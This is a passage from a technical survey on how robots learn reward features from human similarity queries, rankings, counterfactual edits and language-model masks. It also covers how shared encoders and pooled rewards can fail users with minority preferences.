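People may find it hard to list the features they care about, and some features, such as how high a robot carries a cup, do not correspond to any region of an image. To get around this, *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced similarity queries, in which a person picks the two most similar of three trajectories. Two movements that keep the cup low and far from a laptop should count as similar, even if they follow very different paths.

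Let p₁ and p₂ be the two trajectories the person picks and n the third. With d(x,y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖², the encoder φ learns to reduce

L = max(0, d(p₁,p₂) − d(p₁,n) + m) + max(0, d(p₂,p₁) − d(p₂,n) + m),

where m is a margin. Suppose m is 1 and the encoder places p₁ at 0, p₂ at 3 and n at 1 on a line. The first term is 9 − 1 + 1 = 9 and the second is 9 − 4 + 1 = 6, so the loss is 15. If training moves p₂ to 0.5 and n to 3, both terms fall to zero.

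Each term has the same form as the loss in time-contrastive networks, but there the designer decided which frames belong together, as with the crops in CURL. Bobu and colleagues argue that such contrastive learning gets its notion of similarity from the designer's hand-made augmentation rules. Those rules capture visual resemblance, which may have little to do with what a user considers similar, so the encoder can keep many visual details that no user cares about. Bobu and colleagues don't propose dropping the rules altogether, since the rules might remove many irrelevant details with little effort before people's answers refine the result.

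Similarity queries also avoid tying the encoder to one task. A person might want the robot to keep a full mug away from a laptop but put an empty one close to it. These rewards are opposites, but both depend on the mug's distance from the laptop. Bobu and colleagues therefore train the encoder once, freeze it, and use the Bradley-Terry model to learn each reward on top of it from ordinary comparisons.

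#### Results with simulated answers

The first tests used a small grid world and a simulated arm carrying a cup, with the same four relevant features as Merker and colleagues' later simulation. The networks received positions and angles instead of images, 2,037 numbers per trajectory for the arm. A program answered the queries without error by comparing the true feature values. Bobu and colleagues compared SIRL with three alternatives: a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct trajectories without human input; encoders trained on the preferences of one, 10 or 50 simulated people; and an encoder with random weights. SIRL and the preference-trained encoders each received the same number of answers, from 100 to 1,000.

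With 1,000 answers, SIRL's embeddings predicted the four features better than any alternative in both environments, and the rewards built on them were more accurate for 20 new preferences. With only 100 answers in the arm task, SIRL's rewards were no better than those built on the autoencoder if SIRL had started from the autoencoder's weights, and no better than those built on the random encoder if it hadn't.

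The random encoder often beat the preference-trained ones. Bobu and colleagues suggest that an encoder trained on preferences can learn features that only correlate with the answers, and that starting with such a bias is worse than starting from scratch. This fits Tien and colleagues' finding that a reward model can predict preferences accurately from the wrong features.

#### Results with ten people

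The user study kept the arm but reduced the relevant features to two, height above the table and distance to the laptop. Ten people, most with a technical background, each answered 100 similarity queries. Bobu and colleagues trained one encoder on the pooled answers. Each person then answered 100 preference questions for an assigned scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen, which called for carrying the mug high.

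The shared encoder was about twice as predictive of the two features as a random encoder. Rewards built on it also predicted people's preferences better on average, but the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. The encoder was nearly as useful for a person whose similarity answers were not used to train it, so a new user might not have to answer hundreds of similarity queries before teaching the robot a preference.

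The weaker effect is more likely due to errors in the answers than to too few questions, since the study had as many answers as the largest simulation and half as many features. Some participants found that trajectories looked more or less alike depending on the viewing angle. Others struggled to trade off the two features. If trajectory B differs from A by 20 centimetres in height, and C differs from A by 20 centimetres in distance to the laptop, then whether B or C is more like A depends on which difference the person cares about more. An answer that is supposed to be neutral can therefore reflect a preference.

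Bobu and colleagues had also told participants which two features mattered, and they acknowledge that this almost "engineered" how participants thought about the task. The study is evidence that people can convey features they already have in mind. Whether similarity queries can uncover a feature the researchers had not anticipated remains untested.

#### Learning from what people choose to try

In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) collected similar data without telling people what to prefer or asking them to judge similarity. They invited 25 people to design signals for a small wheeled robot that finds lost items, such as a sound meaning "I have it". Participants could browse up to a hundred videos, sounds or head movements at a time and try any of them on the robot. The researchers assumed that the options a person tried share something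 that the ignored ones lack. They formed triplets with two options from one group and one from the other, and used them to train an encoder with the same loss as SIRL.

People spent about 9 seconds on each option they tried, compared with 27 seconds choosing a favourite out of three. The researchers then asked 42 new people to rank signals. For videos and sounds, encoders that used the exploration data predicted the rankings best when combined with a reconstruction loss. For head movements, a random encoder did equally well.

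Dennler and colleagues did not compare their method with explicit similarity queries, so it is unclear how much information is lost with the faster method. They also assumed that every option works, which is reasonable for a chime but not for a robot arm near a person. Someone who already knows the robot well may also have little reason to explore.

### Ranking videos by preference

SIRL's encoder received positions, but most robots have to work from camera images. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, start with an image encoder pretrained on photographs and use human rankings to adjust its last layer. In their method, RAPL, a person ranks three videos from best to worst. If the order is i, j, k, the program infers that i is more like j than like k, with probability

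P = exp(−d(i,j)) / [exp(−d(i,j)) + exp(−d(i,k))].

If d(i,j) is 1 and d(i,k) is 3, for example, P is 0.88. Training adjusts the encoder to make the inferred similarities more probable.

The distance d comes from optimal transport, which matches the frames of one video to those of another so that the total distance between matched embeddings is as small as possible. The reward uses the same matching, giving each frame of the robot's behaviour a higher score the more closely it matches frames in a video the person likes. RAPL uses the rankings only to learn the features, whereas an ordinary preference-based reward model also has to learn the score from them.

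This gives up some of SIRL's generality. A ranking records which behaviour a person wants in one task, so the embedding may omit features that don't affect that preference, and a changed preference would probably require new rankings. The choice of distance also matters, since Mattson and colleagues' variant with a simpler distance produced poor policies from mixed-quality videos.

#### Preferences that a progress reward misses

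Tian and colleagues chose tasks in which it also matters how the robot finishes. In one, the robot has to push an object to a goal without entering a forbidden zone. The alignment-based reward from XIRL, trained on 500 demonstrations, gave high scores to videos in which the robot made progress by crossing the zone. RAPL, trained on 150 ranked triplets, gave them low scores. This task resembles the elbow example, with the forbidden zone in place of the face.

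In another task, a simulated Franka arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 triplets, RAPL's reward led to a success rate of about 70 percent, similar to the rate with the true reward, while the alternatives reached about 10 percent at most. RAPL's rate was about 65 percent with 100 triplets, 58 percent with 50 and 45 percent with 25. An ordinary preference-based reward model improved with 300 rankings, but still did much worse than RAPL with half as many. Maps of the image regions that most influenced this model's embedding showed that it relied partly on the robot's arm and the background.

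A harder version added blocks of various colours and shapes. The simulated person cared about shape but not colour. RAPL succeeded about 65 percent of the time, so its encoder had learned from the rankings to discount colour, without anyone recolouring the images or declaring colour irrelevant.

The reward also transferred to a Kuka arm, although it was trained only on videos of the Franka arm. With no new rankings, the Kuka learned the grouping task about as well as it did with the true reward. The learned reward's correlation with the true reward was lower on the Kuka (0.47) than on the Franka (0.59).

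In all these experiments, a program supplied error-free rankings. The policies received exact object positions instead of images, so the results measure the quality of the reward, not the robot's ability to see. Besides the rankings, RAPL needed ten videos of good behaviour for each task.

#### Twenty rankings from a person

In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) used human rankings and a real robot arm. They first trained policies on 100 demonstrations per task, which showed a mix of good and bad habits. The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, hold a bag of chips by its edges, and place a fork gently in a bowl while holding it by the handle. For each task, the user gave 20 rankings, each comparing several videos of the robot's behaviour. RAPL's reward then generated 200 more rankings automatically, which the researchers used to fine-tune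 the policy.

The table shows the share of 15 test arrangements in which the user approved of the robot's behaviour. The "standard" columns are for an ordinary preference-based reward model that generated rankings the same way. In the last column, people supplied all the rankings used for fine-tuning.

| Task | Before | RAPL, 20 rankings | Standard, 20 rankings | Standard, 60 rankings | Human rankings only, 100 |
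|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Bag of chips | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Tian and colleagues describe this as five times less human data, comparing 20 rankings with 100. The claim holds for the cup and the bag, but on the fork RAPL did worse than the policy trained on human rankings. With 15 arrangements, a difference of 0.1 is only one or two trials. The saving matters because collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day.

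### Asking about a single feature

In work from 2026, the questions tend to be narrower. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* uses a spoken correction to identify which features belong in the reward, and demonstrations to determine how much weight each one gets. A sentence can name the laptop directly, but it is a poor way to specify how many extra centimetres the robot should travel to avoid it.

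*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a method similar to Merker and colleagues', in which the robot itself estimates which features the first demonstrations left unclear and requests new demonstrations that target them. In a simulation of an arm with a coffee cup, this method needed fewer extra demonstrations than random requests did to recover the true reward, and it came close to a version that was told in advance which features were unclear. When the researchers added four more objects to the list of possible features, they used the language model GPT-5.2 to filter out the irrelevant ones before the robot made any requests. If the model wrongly discards a feature, the robot will not ask about it.

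People can also teach a feature by changing the scene. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) considers a robot that should avoid a laptop only while carrying an open cup. The training data includes examples of how the reward changes near the laptop when the cup is open, and examples labelled "no preference" when it is closed. The reward model can thus learn to be sensitive to the laptop in the first case and invariant to it in the second, which a single label of relevant or irrelevant could not express. The researchers produced the examples themselves, so it is unclear how well ordinary users would do.

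## Designer-chosen and user-chosen invariances compared

Asking people which differences matter is worth their time only if it prevents mistakes the designer would otherwise make. A 2023 study by Peng and colleagues comes closest to testing this directly. It describes a factory-trained robot that encounters a customer's glass mug. In their method, the designer supplies the tools for altering images and the user decides which alterations are safe.

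### Asking after a failure

The method, DFA (diagnosis, feedback, adaptation), works as follows:

1. The robot attempts a task in a new scene, and the user says whether it succeeded.
2. If it failed, the user demonstrates the task once in that scene.
3. A program edits the scene, for example by recolouring or removing an object, and runs the unchanged policy on each edited version. It looks for the smallest edit after which the policy's actions match the user's.
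4. The user sees this run and says whether the edited property should matter to the task.
5. If it should not, the program copies the demonstration with every other value of that property, keeps the user's actions, and fine-tunes the policy on the copies.

In step 3, let Φ(s) be a list of the properties of the objects in scene s. The program chooses the edited scene s′ that minimises

the number of entries in which Φ(s′) differs from Φ(s), subject to |a′ₜ − aₜ| < ε at every step t,

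where a′ₜ is the policy's action in the edited scene, aₜ is the user's action and ε is a small tolerance.

Suppose the robot crashes into the coffee table while fetching the glass mug. The program repaints the table, and the robot still crashes. The program then changes the mug from glass to ceramic, and the robot nearly matches the user's movements. Peng and colleagues call this run a counterfactual demonstration, because it shows what the robot would have done in a different scene. The user learns that the glass caused the failure and can say whether material should matter.

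### What people could identify

In a pilot study, five people tried to name the relevant properties in five simulated robot arm tasks without seeing any counterfactuals, and none did better than chance. Two of them included irrelevant properties. When the task was to put a flower on a pan, only the two shapes mattered, but they added the colours because they were unsure what would affect the robot. The other three left out relevant properties. When the task was to put an object on a blue pan, they chose the goal's colour but not its shape, because the goal they saw was a pan and they did not imagine the robot meeting anything else.

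Listing too little is more dangerous than listing too much, because the program may then alter something that matters. An overlong list only keeps the robot from gaining some invariances it could safely have had.

The main study had 20 participants, who gave 240 responses to 12 tasks in three simulated settings: a simple navigation task, a game with keys and doors, and VIMA, a tabletop world for a robot arm. Participants were significantly more accurate at identifying which property had changed when they saw counterfactuals than when they saw the robot's behaviour alone. The gain was largest in VIMA, which has by far the most properties. Peng and colleagues call this a between-subjects comparison, but they also describe showing the counterfactual after the participant had guessed from behaviour. If the same people guessed twice, some of the improvement may have come from guessing a second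 time.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* describes a user study with a similar result. Twelve people gave demonstrations to a real robot arm carrying a mug, after learning that it should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and avoid the laptop and people. When participants first watched the robot carry out what it had learned, their new demonstrations helped no more than those given without guidance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the learned reward fell by 0.016 after watching and by 0.018 without guidance. When the robot named the feature it was unsure about, the quality rose by 0.021. These effects are small, and the robot always named the right feature, which a deployed robot would not always do. Still, both studies suggest that seeing a robot fail is not enough for people to correct it well.

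#### Rejecting a harmful edit

Peng and colleagues also tested whether people would reject an edit that changed a property their goal depended on, such as turning the blue object red when the robot had to go to the blue object. Participants rejected the edit in 79 percent of these cases. Their answers differed significantly from those in matching tasks where the property was irrelevant, so they were not simply approving or rejecting every edit.

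In the remaining 21 percent of cases, DFA would have trained the robot to ignore a colour that its goal depended on. This is the closest available estimate of how often asking people would lead to the loss of something that matters. However, the researchers assigned the goals. People may find it easier to protect a preference of their own, or harder if they have never put it into words.

Suppose a company sells 1,000 robots and mug colour matters to 100 of the buyers. If the factory sets every robot to ignore colour, that setting is wrong for all 100. If the company instead asks every buyer and the 79 percent figure carries over, the robot wrongly learns to ignore colour for only 21 of them. Some of the other 900 may wrongly say that colour matters, but their robots lose only a useful invariance, which more demonstrations can make up for. Sparing 79 buyers requires 1,000 answers, so asking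 is easier to justify when a mistake breaks a laptop than when it brings the wrong mug.

### Whether the answers improved training

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned policies with four ways of choosing what to augment. The first altered every property at random, without human feedback. The second used people's judgements without counterfactuals, the third used their judgements with counterfactuals, and the fourth always altered the right property. More accurate feedback made fine-tuning more efficient, so targeted augmentation needed fewer demonstrations than random augmentation.

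Training used the participants' overall accuracy rather than their individual answers. The program altered the correct property as often as participants had identified it, and otherwise altered a property at random. All the fine-tuning tasks also involved changes that really were irrelevant. The experiment therefore shows that asking users can reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but it does not measure how much damage a wrong answer does or how much asking prevents.

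The policies also learned by imitation, where an altered image paired with the user's action is a complete training example. DFA's results do not show how to use a user's answer in reinforcement learning, where altering the actor's images ruined Grooten and Vanschoren's policies.

### What one answer covers

An object in VIMA can have any of 29 shapes and 81 colours or textures, which makes 29 × 81 = 2,349 variants. If a user says that colour is irrelevant, the program can turn one demonstration into 81 training examples, including the original, and ten demonstrations into 810. The table shows how many variants each possible answer would allow for a single object.

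| Irrelevant properties | Valid versions of one demonstration | Share of all variants (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.04 |
| Shape | 29 | 1.2 |
| Colour | 81 | 3.4 |
| Shape and colour | 2,349 | 100 |

Random augmentation draws from all 2,349 variants. If the user wants a bowl of any colour, 28 out of every 29 variants show a different object, yet the stored action still picks that object up. Adding a second object, such as a pan to put the first one on, raises the number of combinations to about 5.5 million. No user could demonstrate or even look through that many, but a user can sort them by answering a few questions about whole properties, such as colour.

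The 81 examples are less useful than 81 separate demonstrations, because the object stays in the same place and the arm makes the same movement in all of them. DFA also lets a user accept either one value of a property or all of them, so a user who would accept a blue or green mug but not a red one cannot say so. Users also cannot specify that colour matters for mugs but not for plates.

#### Why the answers are so cheap

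DFA needs one demonstration and one judgement per failure. The encoder in SIRL learned from between 100 and 1,000 similarity queries, and sorting videos by quality for the sweeping robots took about 600 ratings. Ordinary augmentation needs only computation, with no human feedback.

DFA can work with so few answers because the designer has already listed the properties that can vary and built an editor that can change each one separately. SIRL requires no such list, so in principle a user's answers could convey a feature that the designer never named.

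The study also did not measure how long users would take to give DFA demonstrations, because a program provided them. The same program tried the edits by brute force, using privileged information about the objects in the scene. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impractical in a cluttered home.

### Differences that nobody raises

Designers can write rules only for the differences they think of. DFA shares this limit because users can judge only the edits they are shown, which come from the designer's list. In the study, some failures came from moving an object, but location was not on the list. The correct answer in those cases was "none", which indicated that the cause was something else without identifying it.

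DFA also cannot find a feature that the policy has already learned to ignore in training. Suppose the robot carries coffee over a laptop because its policy ignores laptops. The user marks this as a failure and demonstrates a detour. The program then removes the laptop, recolours it and swaps it for a book, but the policy's actions stay the same because it ignores whatever is there. No edit to the laptop can make the policy take the detour, so the user is not asked about the laptop. The demonstration still goes into the training data, which may help, but only as one example without augmented copies.

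#### Inferring irrelevance from demonstrations

Designers could avoid asking questions by treating whatever varies across a person's demonstrations as irrelevant. *Robots That Know What to Ask* explains why this is risky. It models the probability that a person demonstrates trajectory τ as

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ is the value of feature i, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating. The demonstrations depend only on the product βᵢθᵢ. If a person cares about the laptop (θ = 2) but was concentrating on keeping the cup upright (β = 0), the product is 0. It would also be 0 if they did not care about the laptop at all. A robot that infers indifference from variation could therefore erase a feature that the person was merely too busy to demonstrate.

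Corrections can be ambiguous too. In one test in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, an irrelevant cup stood next to a relevant laptop. Moving the robot's arm away from one also moved it away from the other, and none of the four models tested could learn from these corrections that only the laptop mattered. One of the models could learn this when the correction instead separated the laptop from the cup by moving the laptop, leaving the robot's path unchanged.

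#### Checking a policy without users

Designers can also test a policy's responses themselves. D'urso and colleagues tested two simulated robots that succeeded in 96 and 90 percent of trials in clean scenes. Average success fell to 30 and 32 percent across 22 changes that the researchers considered irrelevant. The cube-stacking robot never succeeded when irrelevant objects were near the target. The researchers found and repaired weaknesses without asking anyone, and they reused the recorded actions instead of collecting new demonstrations.

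This takes less effort than DFA and finds weaknesses before a customer does. But if a customer cared about one of the changes, the same repair would train the robot to ignore it.

Nobody has shown that people's similarity judgements beat a designer's augmentation rules in a direct comparison. Bobu and colleagues did not test SIRL against an encoder trained by augmentation. A fair test would be to train one encoder on similarity judgements and another on augmented trajectories, then compare how well each helps in learning new users' preferences.

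### Letting a language model choose

A language model can make many of these judgements in place of a person. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues tried this in the same tabletop world in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024). For a command such as "Bring me the heart", GPT-4 answered 110 yes-or-no questions, one for each of the 29 shapes and 81 colours. The program then blacked out everything except the objects that matched the answers and trained a policy by imitation on what remained.

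Eighteen people did the same job twice, once by typing the lists themselves and once by correcting GPT-4's lists. Correcting took significantly less time. Policies trained on GPT-4's lists alone did about as well as those trained on the corrected lists, and both needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary imitation learning.

GPT-4's lists contained mistakes. For a letter with a warm colour on it, GPT-4 accepted dark red and green stripes but not red and green stripes. For a vowel in several colours, it accepted plain yellow. Asking about each candidate separately makes such inconsistencies easy to miss. Designers make mistakes too. The researchers' reference list of consonants left out the letter T, which GPT-4 had included.

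If a wrong answer causes an object to be blacked out, the policy has no way to recover. The researchers trained another version that received both the original and edited images. This version also handled new textures and extra objects better than ordinary imitation did, so a designer may be able to keep the benefit without discarding the rest of the scene.

#### Softer masks for a reward model

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, applied the idea to rewards. Their simulated arm carries a mug, and 19 numbers describe the positions of the arm, table, laptop and person. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o sets mⱼ to 1 for each number j that matters and to 0 for each one that does not. Training then adds the penalty

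Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|,

where r is the learned reward and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise added to number j. The penalty makes the reward invariant to whatever the language model considered irrelevant. Because the numbers stay in the input, the demonstrations can still teach the reward to use one that GPT-4o wrongly dismissed.

With this penalty, the reward model needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than one that used the instruction only as an extra input. Setting the supposedly irrelevant numbers to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from GPT-4o.

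The table shows how accurate those masks were. Precision is the share of the numbers GPT-4o marked as relevant that were in fact relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant numbers that it marked.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Ambiguous, such as "Stay away" | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by a language model | 0.705 | 0.882 |

Recall, the share of relevant numbers that the mask keeps, reflects the risk of erasing something that matters. With clear instructions, GPT-4o kept some irrelevant numbers but never dropped a relevant one. With ambiguous instructions, it missed about 9 percent of the relevant numbers. A second model could compare the demonstration with the shortest path and guess what the person meant before the mask was created. It guessed correctly about three quarters of the time. This step removed many irrelevant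 numbers but did not improve recall.

Hwang and colleagues also measured regret on a real robot arm, this time relative to the best available trajectory. GPT-4o's masks reduced regret by 44.8 percent and perfect masks by 59.4 percent, compared with using the instruction only as an input.

#### Where a model's guess runs out

Language models do better when given some of the user's behaviour. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o compared a user's demonstration with the robot's own best attempt and named a feature that could explain the difference. This is close to DFA with a language model in the user's place. When the robot had to avoid a laptop on the way to a new goal, the resulting behaviour scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.53 when the model listed features from the task description alone, which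 tended to produce many irrelevant ones. The experiments used the true features to decide when the list was complete, but with a real robot the user would have to decide. The method also works only if the model's assumptions match what the user wants.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* also reports that the model's common sense handles widely held preferences easily but fails on personal or counterintuitive ones. Its study with 12 people could not show how serious this weakness is, because the researchers assigned the preferences. Participants typed corrections to keep coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from paper, and a bowling ball away from glass and china, which almost anyone would want. The coffee scene also contained a wooden bowl that was supposed to be irrelevant. If the bowl were an heirloom, its owner might want the coffee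 kept away from it too, but a language model would be unlikely to infer this unless the owner mentioned it.

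## Features that matter to some people and not to others

The owner of an heirloom bowl needs a robot that detects the bowl and keeps coffee away from it. For a neighbour with an ordinary bowl, the same behaviour only makes the robot take longer routes. A company that ships the same encoder to both homes has to decide whether the encoder will represent the bowl.

### What a shared encoder may merge

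In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) worked out how much information an encoder must keep if certain changes to the input don't matter for any later task. They treat two inputs as equivalent when no such task requires distinguishing them. This sorts the inputs into groups, and the encoder needs to keep only the label M(x) of the group that input x belongs to. The smallest number of bits that preserves performance on all the tasks is the entropy of that label, H[M(X)]. Their image compressor needed less than a thousandth of the bits that JPEG uses on ImageNet, without making the images harder to classify.

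The result assumes that all the tasks share the same equivalences, but people's preferences often don't. Suppose user u gives action a in situation x the reward rᵤ(x,a), and write x ~ᵤ x′ if rᵤ(x,a) = rᵤ(x′,a) for every action. If an encoder φ gives x and x′ the same embedding, any reward built on it has to score them alike. It can therefore serve everyone only if

φ(x) = φ(x′) implies x ~ᵤ x′ for every user u.

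Each new user can shorten the list of situations that the encoder may merge, and none can lengthen it.

The coffee robot can face eight situations, which differ in whether there is a laptop on the desk, whether the mug is glass and whether the mug is full. One owner, Ana, cares about the laptop and whether the mug is glass. Another owner, Ben, cares about the laptop and whether the mug is full.

| Encoder | Features it must keep | Situations it must tell apart | Bits, if all eight are equally likely |
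|---|---|---|---|
| For Ana alone | Laptop, material | 4 | 2 |
| For Ben alone | Laptop, fullness | 4 | 2 |
| For both | All three | 8 | 3 |

Ana's encoder can merge a full glass mug with an empty one, and Ben's can merge a full glass mug with a full ceramic one. No pair of situations can be merged for both owners, so the shared encoder can't merge any and must keep all three features, even though each owner could do without one.

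A shared encoder needs to distinguish fewer groups of images if a feature matters only some of the time. Suppose Ana cares only whether a full mug goes near a laptop, and Ben cares only about the mug's material. Each of them needs two groups, so the shared encoder needs four. It can merge a full mug on an empty desk with an empty mug beside a laptop, provided both mugs are made of the same material. Fullness, nearness to a laptop and material each still matter to Ana or Ben, so an augmentation that hides any of them in every image would do harm.

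### Disagreement about relevance and about direction

Ana and Ben disagree about relevance because the mug's material matters to only one of them. People can also agree that a feature matters but want opposite things. One person's preference can also change, as in Bobu and colleagues' example of an owner who wants the mug far from the laptop on some days and close to it on others.

A shared encoder can easily serve people with opposite preferences. Person u's reward can be written as a weighted sum of features, rᵤ = Σᵢ wᵤᵢφᵢ. If φᵢ is closeness to the laptop, one person's weight is −1, another's is +1, and someone who doesn't care has a weight of 0. If an imposed invariance has removed φᵢ, no choice of weights can recover it.

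The simulated users in Hwang and colleagues' work on masked rewards differ both in which features matter to them and in whether they like or dislike those features. Each user can like, dislike or ignore each of five features, such as distance to the laptop. Leaving out the user who ignores everything, that makes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences. Removing one feature for everyone suits the 80 preferences that ignore it and fails the other 162, though real preferences are surely less evenly spread. The 242 preferences involve only 31 different sets of relevant features, so most of the variety is in whether users like or dislike those features, which the weights can capture without changing the encoder. Hwang and colleagues' method chooses which features to ignore separately for each instruction, so one network can ignore the laptop for one person and respond to it for another.

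Opposite preferences cause trouble when everyone shares one reward. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on which 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent the other. A system that always gives the more popular answer disappoints the same 49 percent, and one that gives each answer in proportion to its popularity disappoints everyone about half the time.

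### Ninety users who don't care and ten who do

Pooled training can nearly remove a feature without anyone having declared it irrelevant. Suppose 100 people score a robot that fetches mugs. Ten subtract 1 if it brings a glass mug, and the other 90 don't mind. A model that predicts one penalty c for everybody minimises

0.9c² + 0.1(c − 1)²,

which gives c = 0.1. Now suppose that the glass mug is close by and the ceramic one is in another room, which costs 0.3 in extra time. The ten would rather wait, since 0.3 is less than 1. The learned reward puts the cost of the glass mug at only 0.1, so the robot brings it to everyone.

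The result would be the same with a million users in the same proportions. The average error would also reveal little, because removing material from the model raises the mean squared error only from 0.09 to 0.10. A penalty λc² for responding to material would shrink c further, to 0.1/(1 + λ).

Comparisons can treat a minority worse than scores do. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input. Who gave the answer is one example. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks the alternatives by their Borda count, a voting rule:

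BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ_b p(a,b),

where A is the set of alternatives and p(a,b) is the share of answers that prefer a to b. The rule counts how many people prefer something and takes no account of how strongly. In the mug example, the 90 save time with the glass mug and choose it, so it wins 90 percent of the comparisons and its learned reward is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. That figure would be the same if a glass mug cost each of the ten users 10 points instead of 1, although the average user would then be better off with the ceramic one.

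Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users are well off and prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so training teaches it to mention them less. This benefits the majority slightly but does much more harm to the students who need the grants. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone. But they don't recommend just giving strong preferences more weight, since catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

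### Detecting that raters disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, has the reward model output a range of possible scores for each alternative. In one version it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and when a rater prefers a to b the loss is

−log Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ marks an alternative on which answers conflict. For a whole dataset, they calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the visible input explains. The remainder is due to hidden context.

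They tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but the training data did not label which criterion applied. Training on the helpfulness data alone gave an r² of 0.89, training on the harmlessness data alone gave 0.77, and training on both gave 0.53, so the drop in r² revealed the conflict without labels. A second version of the model, which spreads probability over a fixed set of scores, showed the same pattern with lower values (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41).

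The estimates can also make a system more cautious. The next table shows results, in percentages, for the second version on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The cautious variant ranks answers by the score at the lowest 1 percent of the predicted range instead of the mean.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
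| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Standard | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Distributional, mean score | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Distributional, cautious | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Being cautious led to the harmful answer about half as often as using the standard model, and it lowered accuracy by two points. But the hidden difference between raters was the instruction they followed, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method finds a small group of people with unusual preferences.

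Caution would also give an odd result with the mugs. If the model estimated the scores correctly, the glass mug would have a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, which puts its lowest 1 percent at about −0.8. The ceramic mug scores −0.3 for everyone, so the cautious robot always fetches that one, which is what the ten want but not what the 90 asked for. The method can show that people disagree about glass mugs, but not which of them the robot is serving. A low r² is ambiguous too, because it can result either from disagreement or from the encoder dropping a feature that all the raters care about.

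### Working out what one user wants

Peng and colleagues' preference-conditioned language-guided abstraction, or PLGA, starts from a single user's demonstrations. It extends the earlier method in which GPT-4 picks the objects relevant to a command and the program blacks out the rest:

1. The program looks for two demonstrations of the same command that differ by more than a set distance, although GPT-4's choice of relevant objects gives the same abstraction for both scenes. Something the command doesn't mention must have changed the user's behaviour.
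2. GPT-4 receives the differences between the two scenes and lists preferences that could explain the change, with a probability for each.
3. If the entropy of those probabilities is below 1, the program accepts the likeliest explanation. Otherwise it asks the user.
4. GPT-4 chooses the relevant objects again, this time with the preference included, and the policy trains on the new images.

Two explanations with probabilities of 90 and 10 percent have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the program would go ahead. Four equally likely explanations have an entropy of 2 bits, so it would ask.

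The first experiment covered nine common preferences in a simulated tabletop world, such as sweeping food around a hot stove, with 20 demonstrations of each. Policies trained with PLGA tended to do better than those trained on the command alone, but the difference was significant for only four of the nine. The preferences were also ones that almost anyone would have, so they should be easy for a language model to guess.

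The second experiment deals more directly with preferences that differ between people. Twelve participants stated their own preferences in tasks such as picking up a favourite food. GPT-4's guesses had significantly higher entropy here than for the common preferences, so the program could use entropy to determine when to ask. Policies trained on the participants' answers outperformed those trained on GPT-4's best guess. Participants also found stating a preference much less effort than picking the relevant features from a list. The experiment measured success against the lists that the same participants had made, so it would not have revealed mistakes in those lists.

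In trials on a real Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, the user's demonstrations went around a drill on the floor but straight over a shirt. PLGA inferred that the user wanted to avoid electronics. The robot then avoided a laptop, which had not appeared in any demonstration, and walked across a pair of trousers. Peng and colleagues give no success rate for these trials, but most failures came from the software that names objects in the image.

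PLGA therefore gives each user a separate set of invariances. It requires the user to demonstrate the task both with and without the feature that matters to them, and to behave noticeably differently in the two cases.

### Keeping every feature and personalizing the reward

A designer could avoid choosing between users by keeping every feature in the encoder and learning only the weights for each person. Barreto and colleagues do this for language models. Their reward for person h, given prompt x and answer y, is wₕ·φ(x,y), a weighted sum of learned features. They learn φ from many raters' comparisons, each labelled with its rater. For a new user, they freeze φ and fit only wₕ.

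Each simulated user liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length, which allows 2¹³ = 8,192 different users. With 10 comparisons from each of 500 new users, the model predicted their other choices about 70 percent of the time, and 30 comparisons were enough for it to adapt well. Adjusting the last layer of an ordinary reward model, trained without distinguishing between raters, worked no better than using a model that didn't adapt at all. The ordinary model's features did not capture the differences between people, so personalizing the reward after training did not help.

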